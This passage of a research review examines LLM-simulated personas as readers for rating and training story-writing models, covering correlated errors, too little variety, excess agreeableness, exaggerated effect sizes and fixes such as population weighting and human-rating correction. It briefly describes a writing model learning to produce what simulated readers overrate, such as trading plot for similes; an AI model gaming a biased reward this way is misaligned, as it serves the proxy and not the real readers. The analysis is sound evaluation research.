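The generic reader's advantage over the personas in picking winners is fairly robust. Without the experiments run while randomisation was faulty, it still led by 11 points with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4.1, but its advantage in ranking with Gemini became uncertain. In a less controlled comparison on Reddit titles, the personas picked the winner more often, by 40.3% to 30.2%. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate reactions to marketing copy.

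Better personas may avoid the harm without improving accuracy much. Jung and An tested a panel of simulated readers that combined eight personas, with weights fitted to real clicks. The panel was 71.0% accurate, close to the 70.2% that Opus 5.5 scored on the same pairs without personas. The panel ran on a different Claude model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the personas.

### How many opinions ten personas provide

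Averaging removes only the errors that personas don't share, and personas that run on one language model probably share many. If each persona's error has the same spread, and the errors of any two personas have a correlation of ρ, then n personas carry as much information as this many independent judges:

equivalent number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten personas with a correlation of 0.8 between them are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.22, independent judges. Adding more personas at the same correlation brings this number closer to 1/0.8, or 1.25, but never above it.

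| Correlation between errors | 10 personas | 100 personas | Unlimited personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Suppose each persona's rating of a story is typically wrong by one point. Averaging ten ratings would reduce the typical error to 0.32 points if the errors were independent, but only to 0.91 if they had a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, the twenty personas that voted on El and Zou's sales pitches would have been worth 1.23 independent judges, so a single persona would have provided most of the information. Such votes can still be useful, since real participants also preferred the trained model's pitches.

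The value of 0.8 is an assumption. A developer could measure the correlation by having people and personas rate the same 200 stories, subtracting people's average rating of each story from each persona's rating, and checking how closely the personas' errors match. Park and colleagues give indirect evidence that personas built from demographic prompts share many of their errors. Simulations built from these prompts agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time, so richer descriptions probably make the errors less alike.

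### Too little variety, too much approval

Simulated people differ from each other less than real people do. In Park and colleagues' survey, the standard deviation of answers from simulations based on demographics was 0.70 times that of real people's answers, so the simulations had only about half the variance. For simulations based on interviews and survey answers, the ratio was 0.87. Simulated people's opinions were also too easy to predict from one another. The average absolute correlation between answers to two different questions was 0.36 for the demographic simulations and 0.12 for real people. Personas built this way would probably have similarly predictable tastes, with too few readers who love both experimental poetry and airport thrillers.

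Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that when simulated people talk to each other, their sameness can look like agreement. They imagine a town meeting where simulated farmers, city planners and poor tenants all support the same flood insurance plan, and nobody mentions that some people could lose their homes. The example is hypothetical, but the same could happen in a simulated society of readers.

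Simulated people also tend to be too agreeable. Jung and An cite research in which simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated patient with depression who can become cheerful after a single exchange.

If a simulated audience rates every story one point too high, training with GRPO is unaffected, because GRPO compares drafts within a group and every draft gains the same point. Inflated ratings do harm when some drafts are overrated more than others. A model could then learn to write the kinds of stories that its simulated readers overrate most.

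### Effects of the wrong size

Park and colleagues compared effect sizes in the five psychology experiments, measuring each effect as the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Demographic simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations that used interviews and surveys by 4.9. In one experiment, people showed almost no effect (0.04), but the demographic simulations showed a statistically significant one (0.23). Part of the overestimation comes from simulated answers varying too little, because a smaller standard deviation makes the same difference look larger. But if the simulated standard deviation was 0.70 of the real one in these experiments too, that would inflate effects only about 1.4 times.

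The simulations got the relative sizes of the five effects roughly right, with a correlation of 0.92 for the richest descriptions. According to Jung and An, Graeber and Roth's (2026) review of over 100 simulation studies found a similar pattern: simulations often got the direction of an effect right but were much less reliable about its size. Simulations can also underestimate effects. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, which Jung and An also cite, a language model's uncorrected predictions recovered only 39% of the effect in Upworthy's data.

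Simulated readers only need to rank drafts in the right order to pick the best one. The size of their preferences also matters when training includes a KL divergence penalty. In the earlier example with β = 1, a reward lead of 0.32 made the model write spare prose 58% of the time. If simulated readers exaggerate this lead fivefold, to 1.6, the model will write spare prose 83% of the time. If they exaggerate unevenly, overstating the appeal of similes by a factor of eight and the appeal of a good plot by only a factor of two, the model will learn to sacrifice plot for similes.

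### Choosing personas that match a population

One repair is to choose personas whose answers, taken together, resemble those of real people. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had a language model write over 160,000 personas from people's blogs, tweets and Reddit posts. Another model then took a personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared the results with those of a million people. They gave each persona a weight:

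weight = how common its answers are among people / how common they are among personas

If 10% of people but 25% of personas give a certain pattern of answers, those personas get a weight of 0.4. The program keeps the 70% of personas with the highest weights, then samples from them so that the final set matches the human results more closely.

Existing sets of personas leave considerable room for improvement. On one measure of distance from the human results, the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored between 0.37 and 0.41 without personas and between 0.25 and 0.34 with ten existing sets of personas. The researchers report that their method substantially reduced such errors on seven tests. But a set that matches people's personalities may not match their taste in stories. Choosing or weighting personas from the pool of 160,000 also can't produce a reaction that none of them would have, such as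 boredom at the tenth twist ending.

### Using models before they become assistants

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the sameness and agreeableness of simulated people to instruction tuning. A pretrained model has learned to continue text by millions of different writers, so the paper treats it as a mixture of personas. A sample of someone's conversation narrows the mixture to personas that talk like that person. Instruction tuning replaces much of this variety with one helpful voice.

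Kang and colleagues used five collections of conversations to compare seven models before and after tuning. For the pretrained models, real people's replies were about as predictable as the models' own, as expected if the models have learned how people write. For the tuned models, people's replies were much less predictable than the models' own, which were very predictable. Because pretrained models sometimes go off topic, Kang and colleagues also tried having a pretrained model write several replies and a tuned model pick the most suitable one without changing it. This gave the best overall combination of accuracy and variety.

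The experiments tested whether simulated conversation looks human, but not whether simulated readers like the same stories as real readers. SimBench's results are more mixed. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B's overall score from 13.3 to 27.6, and the pretrained models were better only on the questions that divided people most. Part of the difference may come from the method, because SimBench read the pretrained models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, while the tuned models stated percentages. A pretrained model is still worth trying for a story that divides its readers.

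### Training the simulator

Developers can also train simulators with reinforcement learning. Abdulhai and colleagues trained models to play patients, students and conversation partners, rewarding them for staying in character, and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. An AI judge scored the consistency, so the result doesn't show that the personas became more like real people. Real readers also contradict themselves, so a simulated reader that never does may be less realistic.

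*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator with written criticism as well as a score. The model answers, receives comments from an AI judge rather than from people, and tries again. Training then reinforces the better attempts. Across ten tests, including role play and predicting what other people believe, the average score of a small Qwen model rose from 0.533 to 0.726. Training on scores alone reached 0.678, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.663 without this training. Kang and colleagues cite other research in which training a simulator to score well with an AI judge made it assign lower probability to real people's replies.

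Training on people's own answers or behaviour avoids this problem. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' survey answers, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. The trained model also closed a median of 69% of the gap between the demographic simulations and people on eight measures of distortion, compared with 53.5% for the prompted Claude model. The model needed the interviews and surveys, since training with demographic facts alone reached only 62.2%.

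The training data should also resemble the intended use. Centaur, a Llama model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, while the ordinary assistant version of the same model scored 16.6. The model Jung and An trained on clicks improved much more, but its training and test headlines came from the same website. A simulated reader of fiction would probably need training on reactions to fiction.

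### Correcting simulated ratings with human ones

A small sample of human ratings can correct a simulated audience's average rating without retraining the simulation. Suppose personas give 1,000 new stories an average rating of 5.8 out of 7, and people rate a random 50 of those stories. If the people's average for those 50 is 5.1 and the personas' average is 5.9, the personas' ratings are 0.8 points too high. Subtracting 0.8 from 5.8 gives a corrected average of 5.0 for all 1,000 stories.

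How much the personas add depends on how well their ratings track people's. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of c, and a developer has simulated ratings for a very large number of stories and gives them the best possible weight, then n human ratings are worth about

n / (1 − c²)

If simulated ratings have a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings, combining them with 50 human ratings estimates the average as precisely as 63 human ratings would alone, and a correlation of 0.8 raises that to 139. A poor simulator therefore saves little human work, although the correction stops it from biasing the average.

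This works well for deciding whether a new version of a writing model is better than the old one. It is less useful as a training reward, because subtracting 0.8 from every rating leaves the ranking of the stories unchanged. A developer would have to learn which stories the personas overrate, for example by checking whether the personas' error grows with the number of similes in a story. Fifty ratings would reveal only large errors of this kind.

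### Tastes that form later

None of these tests measured whether a simulator can predict a taste that formed after its training data ended. Jung and An trained their simulator on earlier headlines and tested it on later ones, but all the headlines date from 2013 to 2015, and the underlying language model had been trained on much more recent text. The model could complete only 0.17% of the headlines from memory, so it probably wasn't just recalling them. It may still have learned what kinds of headline were popular in those years.

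For a fair test, researchers would have to collect people's ratings of a set of stories, freeze the simulator, and wait a year. People would then rate those stories again, along with some new ones. The simulator would predict both sets of ratings from a description of what people had read during that year. It would have to do better than repeating last year's ratings, which would be hard to beat if tastes had barely changed. The most informative stories would be those that people had come to like more or less over the year.
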